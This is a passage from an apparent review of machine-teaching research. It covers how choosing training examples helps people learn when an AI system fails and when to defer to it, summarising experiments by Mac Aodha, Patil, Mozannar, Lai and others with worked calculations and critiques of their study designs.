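The adaptive teacher's lead over each of the others was statistically significant. The fixed version used the same method but ignored the learner's answers, so the nine-point gap between the two directly measures what adapting adds. The fixed version also scored three points below random choice, so optimising the lesson for a learner who never makes mistakes apparently didn't help people who made them.

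The adaptive teacher only tied for second place on the leaves. Each class was a genus with several different-looking species, and people tended to learn one species and take it for the whole class. People could make the same mistake about an AI's failures if one label, such as "long documents", covers cases that look different.

An adaptive lesson about an AI would have to ask people to predict whether the AI will be right on each case before showing the result. Johns and colleagues found that people became bored and frustrated when lessons ran past 40 images, so the teaching program would have only a few dozen answers to work out what a person believes.

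### Adding explanations

In all of these lessons, people saw the correct answer but had to work out which part of the image mattered. *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues, 2018) added to each teaching image a heat map that highlighted the areas a neural network had relied on to classify the image. The display switched between the image and the map every half second.

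The EXPLAIN algorithm extends STRICT to more than two classes and favours images that are typical of their class and have heat maps with small, sharply defined areas. Both preferences enter the formula as factors that are the same for every rule, so they affect which images the teacher picks but not the model's prediction of what the learner will believe.

About 40 Mechanical Turk workers took each version of the lesson, which had 20 teaching images and 20 test images. The lessons covered five butterfly species, three retinal conditions and three Chinese characters. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers in the test.

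| Subject | Random images | Random images with heat maps | STRICT, no heat maps | EXPLAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 65.2 | 67.3 | 65.0 | 68.3 |
| Retina scans | 51.1 | 62.6 | 64.6 | 72.4 |
| Chinese characters | 47.1 | 58.9 | 51.9 | 46.4 |

Adding heat maps to random images improved the score every time, by 2 to 12 points. Choosing the images helped less reliably. Among the lessons with heat maps, EXPLAIN's selection raised the score by 1 point for butterflies and 10 for retina scans, but lowered it by more than 12 for Chinese characters.

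The fourth character that EXPLAIN showed belonged to the same class as the third but looked very different, and most learners misclassified it. EXPLAIN gave all its learners the same sequence, so they all saw this image early. With random selection, each learner gets a different sequence, so one poorly chosen image affects few people.

Mac Aodha and colleagues had built the learner's rules from a neural network's measure of similarity, which they suspected did not match how people see handwriting. They asked 51 workers to group the characters by appearance, built new rules from the groupings, and judged by hand which heat maps were easy to read. EXPLAIN's score then rose from 46.4% to 65.4%, the highest for this subject. They changed the rules and the heat map judgments together, so the cause of the gain is uncertain. STRICT does not use the heat maps and gained only about one point with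 the new rules, which suggests that the similarity measure was not the whole problem.

An explanation can also show the learner which feature matters. Suppose someone believes that the document AI fails on scans, and they see it fail on a 90-page scan. The failure fits their wrong rule, so they keep believing it. A note that length caused the failure would contradict the rule. *Near-Optimal Machine Teaching via Explanatory Teaching Sets* (Chen, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2018) models this by splitting each rule into the features to look at and the conclusion to draw from them. An explanation can then contradict the learner's choice of features even when the answer fits the rule. The paper's algorithm, NOTES, has a guarantee of the same form as STRICT's. The paper also proves that, for some problems, the best lesson without explanations can be arbitrarily worse than the best lesson with them.

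NOTES was the best method for simulated learners on all five of Chen and colleagues' image sets. When they tested it with people, about 30 for each method, the gains were smaller, and they could report only that NOTES finished in the top two of three methods on each set. They suggest that people may have used different rules from those in their model. On one set, people also struggled to notice small differences in size, which a simulated learner detects without error.

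### Learners who misjudge the examples

A person who cannot see a difference in size may fail to notice that an example contradicts their rule. The learner in STRICT's model always notices the contradiction, though it may return to the rule later. In a model published in May 2026, Telle and colleagues let the learner make errors of deduction, which are mistakes about whether a rule fits an example. Each pair of rule and example has its own probability of error.

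Their guarantee has two settings, p and q. With probability at least p, the learner ends up with a rule that agrees with the target rule on at least a share q of cases. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.95, at least nine in ten learners should end up with a rule that is right on at least 95% of cases. In the first version of the guarantee, the learner only has to name a good rule, which someone else then applies without error. In the second, the learner must also apply the rule, and mistakes in applying it count. The second version is the relevant one for users of an AI, because they must decide for themselves whether a new document falls under the rule.

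The guarantee holds for what the paper calls a prudent learner, who never discards a rule but counts how many examples seem to fit each one and chooses the rule with the highest count. If there are two rules, for instance, the teacher might have two examples that fit only the correct one. The learner misjudges whether a rule fits the first example 10% of the time, and the second 20% of the time. If the teacher shows only the second example, the learner must judge it correctly against both rules, so the probability of choosing the correct rule is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. That probability is 0.81 with only the first example and 0.89 with both. A teacher who ignored the errors would have no reason to prefer the first example or to show both.

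When the chance of error depends only on the example and is below one half, extra examples never reduce a prudent learner's chance of success. For a learner who discards rules, however, each extra example is another chance to throw out the true rule by mistake. If people are more like prudent learners, a few redundant examples are an easy precaution.

The paper's experiments tested only GPT-5-nano on the prime-divisor task, not people. When one number was enough, simple selection methods that accounted for the measured errors found numbers on which the model was wrong at most 2% of the time. In a harder version, the model had to find the prime that divides one number but not another. The same methods picked pairs on which it was wrong 39% to 100% of the time, because errors of deduction now explained less of its failure.

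To choose examples this way, the teacher has to know how often the learner misjudges each combination of rule and example. Telle and colleagues measured this by asking GPT-5-nano about each pairing of 1,000 numbers with five primes 20 times, 100,000 questions in all. A teacher of human learners would have to estimate these error rates from far fewer answers.

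## Learners who compare new cases with remembered ones

The learners described so far all believe some rule about the AI, but learners in an exemplar model don't need one. They remember the cases they have seen, compare each new case with those memories, and tend to give the answer that went with the most similar ones. A user wondering whether to trust the document AI with a 70-page contract would recall documents it has already handled and give the most weight to those most like the contract.

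Exemplar models have a long record of matching how people learn categories, which is why Patil and colleagues built a teacher around one. They chose the generalized context model, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky published in 1986. For two classes, A and B, it gives the probability that a person puts a new case x in class A:

> P(A | x) = (b + S_A)^γ / [(b + S_A)^γ + (b + S_B)^γ]

S_A is the total similarity between x and all the remembered examples of class A. Each example contributes e^(−c × d), where d is its distance from x, so an identical example contributes 1 and a distant one almost nothing. The scaling parameter c sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The background similarity b represents irrelevant memories that come to mind. It adds the same amount to both classes, which moves the probability of choosing each class towards one half, especially when x is not much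 like any remembered example.

The response parameter γ determines how strongly a difference between the two totals affects the person's choice. If γ is 1, the chance of answering A is A's total divided by the sum of both totals. If γ is very large, the person nearly always picks the class with the higher total.

Patil and colleagues interpret γ as memory capacity, based on a related model in which a person recalls memories one at a time. Each memory counts as a vote for its class, and the person answers once one class is γ votes ahead. The two models give the same answers on average. Someone with a low γ answers after a small lead, which may be due to chance. One of the paper's reviewers found this interpretation hard to follow. "Capacity" is a slightly misleading word, because the model learner stores every example and γ limits only how much it retrieves before answering.

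People may adjust that limit to suit the decision. In *Flexible decisions arise from resource-rational memory sampling*, Nicholas, Chen and Mattar (2026) tracked people's eyes as they made choices in front of a blank screen. People looked towards the places where they had originally seen the relevant items, and these glances influenced their choices. A neural network reproduced both the choices and the eye movements by learning to balance the effort of retrieving a memory against the expected gain. If people work this way, γ should be higher when a mistake would be more serious, so the same user would have a higher γ in a contract review than in a casual chat.

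### A worked prediction

Patil and colleagues fitted the model to people's answers in an earlier category-learning experiment and got b = 5.066, c = 2.964 and γ = 4.798. At this value of c, similarity halves for every 0.23 of distance on a scale from 0 to 1.

For example, if a document AI fails above 50 pages and 1 on the scale stands for 100 pages, the teacher shows ten successes at 0.435 (roughly 44 pages) and ten failures at 0.565 (roughly 57 pages). The user then has to predict what the AI will do with a 90-page document, which should be easy.

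The failures are 0.335 away, so each contributes 0.370, and ten of them plus b total 8.77. The successes are 0.465 away and contribute 0.252 each, for a total of 7.59 including b. The first total is 16% larger than the second. Raising their ratio to the power of 4.798 gives odds of about 2 to 1, so the user correctly expects a failure with a probability of 0.67.

The table compares this lesson with one that uses ten successes at 10 pages and ten failures at 90 pages. It also adds a harder test case just over the limit.

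| Examples shown | γ | Chance of being right about 90 pages | Chance of being right about 55 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the limit | 4.798 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Far from the limit | 4.798 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Near the limit | 47.98 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| Far from the limit | 47.98 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

After the lesson near the limit, the learner with the fitted γ has at most a 76% chance of being right about any document, whatever its length. The lesson far from the limit makes the learner almost certain to be right about clear cases but slightly less accurate on borderline ones. With γ ten times higher, the choice of lesson makes little difference.

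### Sorting lines by length

Patil and colleagues tested these predictions by asking people to sort lines on a screen into two classes by length. A program searched for the 20 training lines that would minimise the fitted learner's errors on 60 test lines, whose lengths were evenly spaced over the whole range. Class membership was partly random, so even the best possible rule would be wrong 21.6% of the time.

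The program put the lines in two tight clumps far from the boundary, at about 0.13 and 0.87. When a reviewer asked why the clumps were not at the very ends, Patil and colleagues replied that γ determines their position and that moving them increases the error. The formula suggests this is because lines at the extremes would be less similar to the ones in the middle, where b would then outweigh the difference between the classes.

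For a learner with γ ten times higher, many sets were equally good, and the researchers used two of them. One had clumps of lines near the boundary, at 0.435 and 0.565, and the other spread its lines evenly outwards from it. Each person in a fourth group got a different random set.

They randomly assigned 600 workers on Mechanical Turk to the four kinds of set. Each worker classified the 20 training lines one at a time, learning after each answer whether it was correct, and then classified the 60 test lines without feedback.

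| Teaching set | Predicted error with the fitted γ | Predicted error with γ ten times higher | How people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumps far from the boundary | 24.5% | 21.6% | joint best |
| Spread out | 26.1% | 21.6% | joint best |
| Random | 33.2% on average | 26.2% on average | third |
| Clumps near the boundary | 39.7% | 21.6% | worst |

People who studied lines near the boundary did significantly worse than people who studied random ones. This comparison best separates the two versions of the model, because only the version with the fitted γ predicts the difference. Poor eyesight does not explain the difference, since 97% of participants could tell at the end which of the two near-boundary lines was longer when they saw them side by side. However, comparing a line with a remembered one is harder.

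The model's best set did not beat the spread-out set, which was if anything slightly ahead. The predicted gap was only 1.6 percentage points, too small for an experiment of this size to detect. The results are good evidence against crowding examples near the boundary, but they don't show that solving the optimisation problem works better than simply spreading the examples out.

Everyone in the random group had a different set, so the researchers could also check whether the model predicted who would learn well. The correlation between predicted and actual error was 0.27 with the fitted γ and 0.20 with the higher γ, so the model explained at most about 7% of the variation between people.

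One reviewer also called random selection "a pretty low bar" and noted that the experiment used only one pair of classes. Another objected that the teacher could label a line only according to its side of the boundary, which by design made its labels more consistent than real ones. The random sets had no such restriction, and their feedback was sometimes contradictory. The two best sets therefore beat random lines through both better placement and cleaner labels. But the clumps near the boundary had equally clean labels and still did worse than random lines, so placement clearly matters.

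The second reviewer also complained that the model doesn't account for the order of examples, even though people with limited memories tend to favour recent ones. *Unlearn What You Have Learned* (2018) deals with this by modelling a learner whose memory of each example fades exponentially. Its teacher balances the usefulness of examples against their diversity, and the paper describes the results of a trial with people as promising.

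### Why the theories disagree about the boundary

The advice to show the boundary pair comes from the theory of consistent learners, for whom a success at 60 pages proves that the AI can handle every shorter document. An exemplar learner takes that success only as evidence about documents of similar length. Since a 61-page document is almost the same length, the AI's failure on it nearly cancels out the evidence from the success.

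They do not cancel out for an exemplar learner with a very high γ, who acts on the slightest difference in similarity and so also does well with examples near the boundary. The choice between the two recommendations therefore depends less on whether people store rules or cases than on how dependably they act on small differences.

In the models of Khan and colleagues and of Singla and colleagues, starting with clear examples is better only when learners are unsure which feature matters. Length was the only feature that mattered in the line experiment, and teaching with examples near the boundary still worked badly, so learners' limited retrieval of remembered examples is a separate reason to prefer clear cases.

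Telling people in one sentence that the AI has a single page limit might change this. They would then need to remember only one number, and could use the boundary pair much as a consistent learner would. Patil and colleagues did not test lessons that included such an instruction.

### Idealised training

Psychologists use "idealisation" to mean making the training cases cleaner than the real ones. The teacher can reduce the variation within each class, move the examples away from the boundary, or give every ambiguous case its more common answer.

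*Determinants of learning difficulty and boundary uncertainty in unidimensional category learning* (Giguère and Love, 2011) reports three studies of idealised training. In two, people learned perceptual categories. In the third, they predicted the results of real baseball games after training on either actual or idealised results. Idealised training led to better performance in all three, even though the tests used actual cases. Giguère and Love published a fuller account in 2013, and Patil's fitted values are based on data from one of its experiments. According to Medical Xpress (2013), people who trained on ideal outcomes predicted baseball games about as well as a computer model optimised for the task.

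In *Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training*, Hornsby and Love (2014) extended the method to medical images. Nobody can measure a mammogram's distance from the boundary between normal and tumorous, so they ran a preliminary study to find relatively unambiguous images. People who trained only on those images became better at classifying mammograms. A developer could sort an AI's successes and failures the same way, by asking a group of people which ones they find easy to predict.

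Other research on medical images gives less clear guidance. *The easy-to-hard training advantage with real-world medical images* compared lessons that went from easy to hard with lessons that went from hard to easy, and found no direct evidence in favour of either. This result is about the order of the images, not which ones to include.

Idealised lessons may also lack variety. *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs* describes six experiments in which novices learned to spot fractures in X-rays of the pelvis. They did better on new images when they had trained on more images, which suggests that variety helps. The task may have been easy, since the novices did better than chance before any training. Lessons can be both idealised and varied if the teacher chooses clear cases that differ in everything except the feature that matters.

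### The case for treating people as strong learners

In *Gradient-Based Algorithms for Machine Teaching*, Wang, Nagrecha and Vasconcelos (2021) model the student as an optimal learner, who always finds the rule with the lowest error on the examples shown, rather than as a limited one. Their students are online workers who learn to label specialised images. The researchers assume that these workers try their best, because they choose to take part and the people who hire them rate their performance. The researchers also argue that people usually learn from a few examples at least as well as machine learning programs do. The studies they cite for people's learning ability concern subjects such as foreign-language aptitude and learning in firms, which are quite different from remembering twenty butterflies.

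The MaxGrad algorithm uses a neural network, already trained on everyday images, in place of the student. At each step, the teacher adds to the teaching set the image that the network gets most wrong, then retrains the network on the whole set.

Wang and Vasconcelos (2021), in *A Machine Teaching Framework for Scalable Recognition*, compared MaxGrad with other methods on the butterflies and Chinese characters that Mac Aodha and colleagues had used. They also added explanations to some lessons. When a worker chose the wrong class, the program showed an image from that class beside the teaching image and marked the regions that distinguished the two classes. Each lesson had 20 teaching images and 20 test images, and 40 workers took each version. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

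| How the program chose the images | Butterflies | Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 65.2 | 47.1 |
| By the best earlier method for that subject | 76.1 | 65.4 |
| By MaxGrad | 80.3 | 81.9 |
| At random, with explanations | 74.6 | 71.1 |
| By MaxGrad, with explanations | 83.0 | 83.8 |

MaxGrad's large lead over random images may partly reflect a difference in workers, because the scores for random images are the same as those Mac Aodha and colleagues reported in 2018 and apparently come from that experiment. The last two rows are a fairer test because only the choice of images differs. There, MaxGrad leads by 8 points on the butterflies and 13 on the characters. Individual scores varied so much that the butterfly gap could be chance, though the character gap probably isn't.

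These results conflict with the line experiment less than they seem to. An image that the network gets badly wrong may lie well inside one class, rather than near a boundary, and look like a member of another, so showing it corrects a confident mistake. Wang and Vasconcelos found that their version of the algorithm chose some normal images along with unusual poses, blurry pictures and half-hidden or camouflaged subjects. They suggest that these images push people to attend to the features that distinguish the classes. Finding the right feature is the main difficulty with butterflies, whereas people in the line experiment only had to judge length.

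Johns and colleagues avoid the dispute by using each person's answers to estimate what they know, without making assumptions about how people learn. People taught this way did better than those taught by the other methods in the experiment.

### Clear and borderline failures of an AI

None of these experiments taught people about an AI system, so what they imply for such lessons has to be inferred. If users can retrieve only some of the examples they have seen, a lesson about the AI that fails on documents over 50 pages should show it succeeding on very short documents and failing on very long ones. Users would then be confident about most documents and unsure about those near the limit. If users are strong learners, the lesson should concentrate on results that contradict their expectations, such as a failure on a plainly written 65-page report that resembles the documents the AI usually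 gets right. A developer who does not know which description fits the users could spread the examples over the whole range, since no other method did better in the line experiment.

The best choice of examples also depends on the cases users will bring. Patil's test lines covered every length equally. If nearly all of a firm's documents are close to 50 pages, borderline examples work better even in the fitted model, giving a 0.71 chance of being right about a 55-page document instead of 0.63.

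Idealised answers are particularly risky when people are learning how reliable an AI is. The lease-reading AI is right on 90% of leases up to 60 pages long, so an idealised lesson would show it succeeding on every lease in that range. This would teach people to predict the most likely result correctly. But the reader in that example is right on 95% of leases up to 30 pages, and should not defer to the AI on those. After seeing the AI succeed on every one of these shorter leases, the reader would probably conclude that the AI is more accurate.

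## Choosing examples that teach when to defer to an AI

The lease reader has to compare the AI's accuracy with their own to decide when to use it. Mozannar and colleagues developed a method for choosing examples that teach this comparison, and tested it on crowd workers.

### The best decision on each case

In their model, a person and an AI face the same cases. The person's own predictor gives the answer they would reach without help. The deferral rule, r, equals 1 for cases on which the person uses the AI's answer and 0 for the rest. The loss of the pair is then

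> L(r) = average over cases x of [r(x) × loss of the AI's answer + (1 − r(x)) × loss of the person's own answer]

If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs nothing, L is the share of cases that the pair gets wrong. The lesson changes only r. The person gets no better at reading leases and the AI stays the same, so any gain has to come from giving each case to whichever of them is more likely to get it right:

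> r*(x) = 1 if the person's expected loss on x is greater than the AI's, and 0 otherwise

The table gives the error rates of four deferral rules, assuming that every lease length from 1 to 100 pages is equally common. As before, the AI is right on 90% of leases up to 60 pages and 40% of longer ones. The reader is right on 95% of leases up to 30 pages and 70% of longer ones, and the colleague is right on 95% at every length.

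| Deferral rule | Reader's error rate | Colleague's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never use the AI | 22.5% | 5% |
| Always use the AI | 30% | 30% |
| Use it up to 60 pages, where it is usually right | 18% | 8% |
| Use it only from 31 to 60 pages | 16.5% | 6.5% |

Someone who has learned only where the AI is accurate would follow the third rule. For the reader, this rule is much better than always using the AI, but 1.5 points worse than the best rule. For the colleague, it would raise the error rate from 5% to 8%, even though the lesson about the AI was entirely accurate.

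The comparison matters just as much when the AI decides which cases to pass to a person. In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) argue for training such an AI to make up for the person's weaknesses rather than to have the lowest average error.

To work out r* for a pool of past cases, the teacher needs the correct answers, the AI's answers and an estimate of how well the person would have done alone. A developer usually already has the first two, but the estimate requires observing people doing the task without help.

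### A learner who generalises within a radius

The learner model starts with a prior rule, which is what the person would do before the lesson, such as always using the AI. Each taught example consists of a case, the best decision for that case and a radius. The person applies the decision to every new case within the radius. If several examples cover a new case, the person decides by a vote among them, and if none does, the person uses the prior rule.

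As in an exemplar model, people compare new cases with remembered ones. But here an example has no influence beyond its radius, and the learner makes no random errors.

Suppose the lease reader starts by using the AI for everything, with an error rate of 30%. The teacher shows an 81-page lease, the decision "answer yourself" and a radius of 20 pages, which covers every lease longer than 60 pages. The error rate falls to 18%. The teacher then shows a 15-page lease with the same decision and a radius of 15 pages, which covers the short leases. The error rate falls to 16.5%, the lowest rate this pair can reach.

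A reader who starts out never using the AI needs a different lesson. One lease of about 45 pages, with the decision "use the AI" and a radius of about 15, takes that reader from 22.5% to 16.5%. The first reader would learn nothing from the same example, because that reader already uses the AI on such leases.

The distance between cases is easy to measure when they are compared by page length. For questions or photographs, a program usually converts each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how far apart the lists are. A person may group the cases quite differently, as Mac Aodha and colleagues suspected their learners did with Chinese characters.

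### Choosing and teaching the examples

The teacher selects examples greedily. For each case in the pool and each possible radius, it calculates how much the pair's loss would fall if the learner applied the decision that widely, then adds the combination that reduces it most. It then repeats the search, given what the learner now knows. In the lease example, the 81-page lease comes first because it removes 12 points of error, compared with 1.5 for the 15-page lease.

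A consistency constraint limits the radius by requiring that at least a share α of the cases within it have the same best decision as the example. An α of 1 allows no exceptions. A lower α allows wider regions, but the lesson is then wrong for some of the cases it covers.

A single example does not show the learner how far its lesson extends. The teacher therefore adds contrasting examples, which pair cases inside the radius where the lesson applies with cases outside it that call for the opposite decision. For instance, after showing a 65-page lease that the reader should handle alone, the teacher could show a 58-page lease on which the AI does better, to make clear that the advice has a limit nearby.

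Each part of the lesson has four steps:

1. The person answers a question or lets the AI answer it.
2. The person sees the correct answer and how the AI did.
3. The person studies the contrasting examples.
4. The person writes down a lesson in their own words, such as "don't use the AI for questions about plants".

The fourth step gives people something to consult later and gives researchers a record of how each person interpreted the examples, which a test score alone would not provide.

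### What the guarantee promises

Mozannar and colleagues proved that greedy selection cannot fall too far behind the best lesson with the same number of examples:

> loss after the greedy lesson ≤ (1 − 1/e) × loss after the best lesson + (1/e) × loss under the prior rule

The number 1/e is about 0.37. If the pair's loss is 40 under the prior rule and would be 10 after the best lesson, the bound is 0.63 × 10 + 0.37 × 40, or about 21.

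The reasoning is similar to the argument for greedy selection with a consistent learner. If the best lesson has nine examples, each greedy choice closes at least a ninth of the remaining gap. After nine choices, at most (8/9)^9 of the original gap remains, or about 35%, and this limit rises towards 37% for longer lessons. Greedy selection therefore achieves at least 63% of the possible improvement.

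The proof requires α to be 1 and the person to learn exactly the radius the teacher intended. When α is 1, no radius contains exceptions, so two examples that recommend opposite decisions never cover the same case, and a new example never undoes what an earlier one taught. Without that condition, an extra example can make things worse, and the argument about closing a share of the gap fails.

People could easily learn the wrong radius. Suppose the reader who always uses the AI sees the 81-page lease and concludes that they should answer for themselves on any lease over 40 pages. Their error rate falls to 22% instead of 18%, because they stop using the AI on leases of 41 to 60 pages, where it would have helped.

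Requiring α to be 1 also makes the method awkward for irregular errors. A developer with only one recorded answer per lease will find scattered failures among the short leases. A single such failure inside a region's radius can violate the constraint, so the regions shrink until each covers only a few cases and the lesson needs a great many regions.

### When the teacher knows less about the person

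The paper's simulations cover cases where the teacher lacks some of the information the calculation needs. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the simulated learner's deferral rule after the lesson and the best possible rule.

| What the teacher knew | Gap to the best rule |
|---|---|
| Everything about the learner | 6.4 |
| Everything except the prior rule | 6.9 |
| Everything except the learner's own errors | 13.5 |
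| Neither of these, and the learner's radius was noisy | 15.1 |

Not knowing the prior rule made the result only half a point worse, while not knowing the learner's errors more than doubled the gap. Based on the model, this is probably because a teacher who doesn't know the prior rule still recommends the right decision for each region, though it may waste examples on things the person already does. If the teacher doesn't know where the person goes wrong, however, it can't work out which decision is right, so it may tell the person to use the AI on cases they would have handled better themselves.

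A developer with a limited budget should first find out how well people do without the AI. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) had 25 people look for traffic lights in blurred road images, first alone and then with an AI's help but no lesson on when to defer to it. The first round showed where people make mistakes, and the second showed when they rely on the AI by default.

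All the simulated learners followed the radius model, so the simulations measure the harm from getting its settings wrong, but not the harm from using the model for a person who learns in some other way. They also don't test the guarantee, because they used DOUBLE-GREEDY, a variant of the algorithm that the proof does not cover.

The 2023 paper also compared DOUBLE-GREEDY with other ways of dividing cases into regions, including K-means, a standard method for grouping similar items. Each method produced ten regions, and the researchers labeled each region with the better decision, "use the AI" or "ignore it". They then calculated how often the person and the AI together would be wrong on new cases if the person followed these rules perfectly.

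| Task | Error rate with DOUBLE-GREEDY | Error rate with K-means |
|---|---|---|
| Finding traffic lights in road images | 18.9% | 19.0% |
| Answering multiple-choice questions | 46.1% | 45.3% |
| Judging the sentiment of a text | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Finding people in photographs | 23.8% | 23.2% |

DOUBLE-GREEDY was no better than K-means on three of the four tasks, and its lead on the other was well within the margin of error. This kind of guarantee compares greedy selection with the best possible lesson, so a much simpler method may come just as close. The comparison with K-means also depends on how well the regions carry over to cases the teacher has not seen, which the guarantee does not address.

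### The trial with crowd workers

Mozannar and colleagues tested their lesson on a question-answering task in which people had to combine facts from more than one passage. They divided 150 crowd workers into three groups of 50. Two groups worked through nine teaching questions before the 15-question test, and the third received no teaching.

The simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others, so a worker who identified the topics would know exactly when to use it. The researchers had also examined a real question-answering model, but its errors did not form clear regions. The trial therefore tested whether people can learn a perfectly regular pattern, and most real systems would be harder to learn about.

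One taught group received the researchers' own lesson, and the other received a lesson based on LIME, a technique that explains a model's answer by estimating how much each word contributed to it. About half of the first group wrote down the right conclusions about the AI, compared with 14 of the 50 people in the LIME group. A simple significance test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.04, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

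Workers who drew the right lessons did significantly better on the test than those who did not. This is the paper's main positive result, but the workers sorted themselves into the two groups. A careful reader is more likely both to spot the pattern in nine questions and to answer the next fifteen correctly, so some of the difference would probably have appeared even if the lesson had been useless.

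Comparing everyone who received the lesson with everyone who did not would avoid this problem, but the groups also differed in that the untaught one saw the AI's answers. Those answers could have helped people, who could check them against the passages, or misled them. In a study of decisions about tutoring, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that novices who trusted the AI's suggestions were more accurate overall but also accepted more of its wrong ones. The AI in the trial was wrong on every question in some topics, so seeing its answers could have lowered scores considerably there. Because the groups differed in two ways, comparing their scores does not isolate the effect of the lesson.

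The two taught groups also received different instructions. Those in the researchers' condition asked people to name a topic and included a sample lesson, while the LIME instructions did neither. Since the AI's errors depended entirely on topic, asking for a topic reveals the hardest part of the problem. People who know that topic matters need only note which topics the AI got wrong. Without that hint, they may spend the nine questions considering passage length or question wording. Asking for a topic could therefore explain some or all of the gap between 25 people and 14.

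The selection also assumed that everyone in the taught group would act the same way by default and make the same errors. In the simulations, not knowing the learner's errors hurt results far more than any other omission. A lesson fitted to each worker might have done better than the one in the trial, but each worker would have had to answer many questions first.

### Knowing a lesson and acting on it

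During the test, workers could see the lessons they had written, but they often ignored them. Some used the AI on topics where they had noted that it fails, or answered for themselves on topics where they had recommended using it.

The notes were on the screen, so forgetting cannot explain this. People may have been unable to tell whether a lesson applied. Someone who wrote "bad at questions about plants" still has to decide whether a question about a botanist's birthplace counts. Telle and colleagues allow for this difficulty in the version of their guarantee that requires the learner to apply the rule as well as name it. The learner in the radius model never has this difficulty, because every new case is either inside or outside a radius.

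Another possibility, suggested by Stringham and colleagues, is that people may defer to the AI when they are unsure of their own answers, even if they expect it to be wrong. They taught 20 people about a language model's weaknesses, using questions from a task where an earlier study had found that teaching did not improve team accuracy. The participants got better at predicting the model's errors, but the study had no untaught group for comparison.

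Deferring to an AI that is usually wrong can be the right decision. Someone who has to guess among four answers will be right 25% of the time, so they should defer to an AI that is right 40% of the time on such questions. An observer who knows only that the AI is usually wrong on these questions would call this overreliance. In the crowd-worker trial, however, the AI was never right on its bad topics, so even a blind guess would have been better.

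A larger experiment shows that people's behaviour can respond only weakly to what they have just seen. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI attempt ten diagrams. Before each result, they predicted whether the AI would succeed, and they earned 10 cents for each correct prediction. The AI failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Everyone used the same interface, so only the pattern of errors differed between groups.

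Participants then saw a summary of the results, including the error rate, and bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams. Each successful diagram earned 50 cents. For each task the program drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the AI. Under these rules, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the chance is worth.

| Errors in ten attempts | Value of the chance at the observed success rate | Average bid |
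|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

The middle column assumes that people don't mind risk and expect the AI to do as well for them as it did in the demonstration. Under these assumptions, the value falls by 20 cents from the first row to the last, but the bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the AI in the second part, so they may reasonably have expected it to do worse than in the demonstration. That would explain why the bids were low, but not fully why they changed so little.

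Whether the AI failed on simple or complex diagrams made even less difference. People who had seen it fail on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen it fail on complex ones bid 25 cents, a gap that chance could easily produce. In a questionnaire, failures on simple diagrams did lower people's expectations of AI slightly more than failures on complex ones.

That is discouraging for a teacher who can only influence people by choosing examples, but average bids can miss learning. Someone who has learned that the AI fails on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, which could leave the average unchanged. An experiment on deferral would need to measure decisions case by case.

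### Selected examples against random ones

A direct test of optimal selection would give two groups the same screens, instructions and number of examples, but choose the examples by algorithm for one group and at random for the other. The crowd-worker trial had no group with random examples, so it cannot show whether the selection algorithm helped. It does show that about half of the people who studied nine questions, with contrasting cases and a prompt to name a topic, could work out where an AI fails when its errors follow a very regular pattern.

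The trials in the 2023 paper by Mozannar and colleagues also leave the question open. On the traffic-light task, one group learned about regions found by the new method and another about regions found by an existing algorithm. But the second group completed only the first two steps of the lesson, attempting an example and getting feedback, and never saw a description of each region or the other images in it. No group saw random examples.

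The closest thing to a direct test is an older study, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020), which taught people to recognise fake hotel reviews rather than when to defer to an AI. The lessons used a simple classifier that was right 86% of the time. In each lesson, participants judged ten reviews. After each one, they saw the correct answer, the classifier's answer and the ten words that had most influenced the classifier, coloured red or green according to which answer they supported. They then judged 20 new reviews without help.

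The researchers chose the ten reviews in three ways. One lesson used random reviews. Another used SP-LIME, which greedily picks reviews that together contain as many of the classifier's important words as possible, and which has the same 63% guarantee as the deferral teacher. The third used the researchers' own algorithm, which repeated important words after a gap of at least three reviews, because spaced repetition helps people remember. Of the other three groups, one read guidelines, one received both guidelines and spaced examples, and one had no training. Each of the six groups had 80 people.

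Lai and colleagues predicted, before collecting any data, that selected examples would beat random ones, but they found no significant difference between any of the lessons. People scored around 60% after every kind of lesson. Compared with no training, only random examples (p = 0.007) and written guidelines (p = 0.02) significantly improved scores. With 80 people per group and 20 test reviews each, the experiment could easily have missed a three- or four-point advantage from selecting examples, but it would have detected a large one.

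Interviews with 16 other participants suggest what went wrong. A lesson of ten reviews highlights up to 100 words, and seven of the 12 people who had studied selected examples tried to memorise words or match patterns. All 12 were confused about why the program had highlighted those words, and one could not "find a rhyme or reason" for them. SP-LIME counts a word as covered once it has appeared in one review, so the lesson may have been close to optimal for a learner who remembers every word after seeing it once and doesn't need to know why it was highlighted.

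Help during the test improved accuracy much more than any lesson beforehand. In a second experiment, also with 480 people, the red and green highlights stayed visible while participants judged new reviews, and accuracy rose above 70%. Adding the classifier's answer did not significantly improve accuracy further. For deferral, the equivalent would be a note beside each new case showing how well the AI does on similar cases.

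It is unclear how far these results apply to deferral, because the lessons taught people to tell fake reviews from real ones. The classifier also happened to be right about every review in the lessons, so they could not have taught anyone when it fails. No one seems to have run a comparable trial for deferral, although adding one group to the crowd-worker study would be enough. That group would get the same prompts and contrasting examples, but its nine questions would be drawn at random.

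## Teaching AI failure patterns in words and measuring what people learned

The workers who studied nine questions had to work out for themselves which topics the AI got wrong, and about half did. A developer could instead use a program to find the failure patterns and describe them in words, then teach people the descriptions. This can help only if the AI's errors follow rules that people can remember and recognise.

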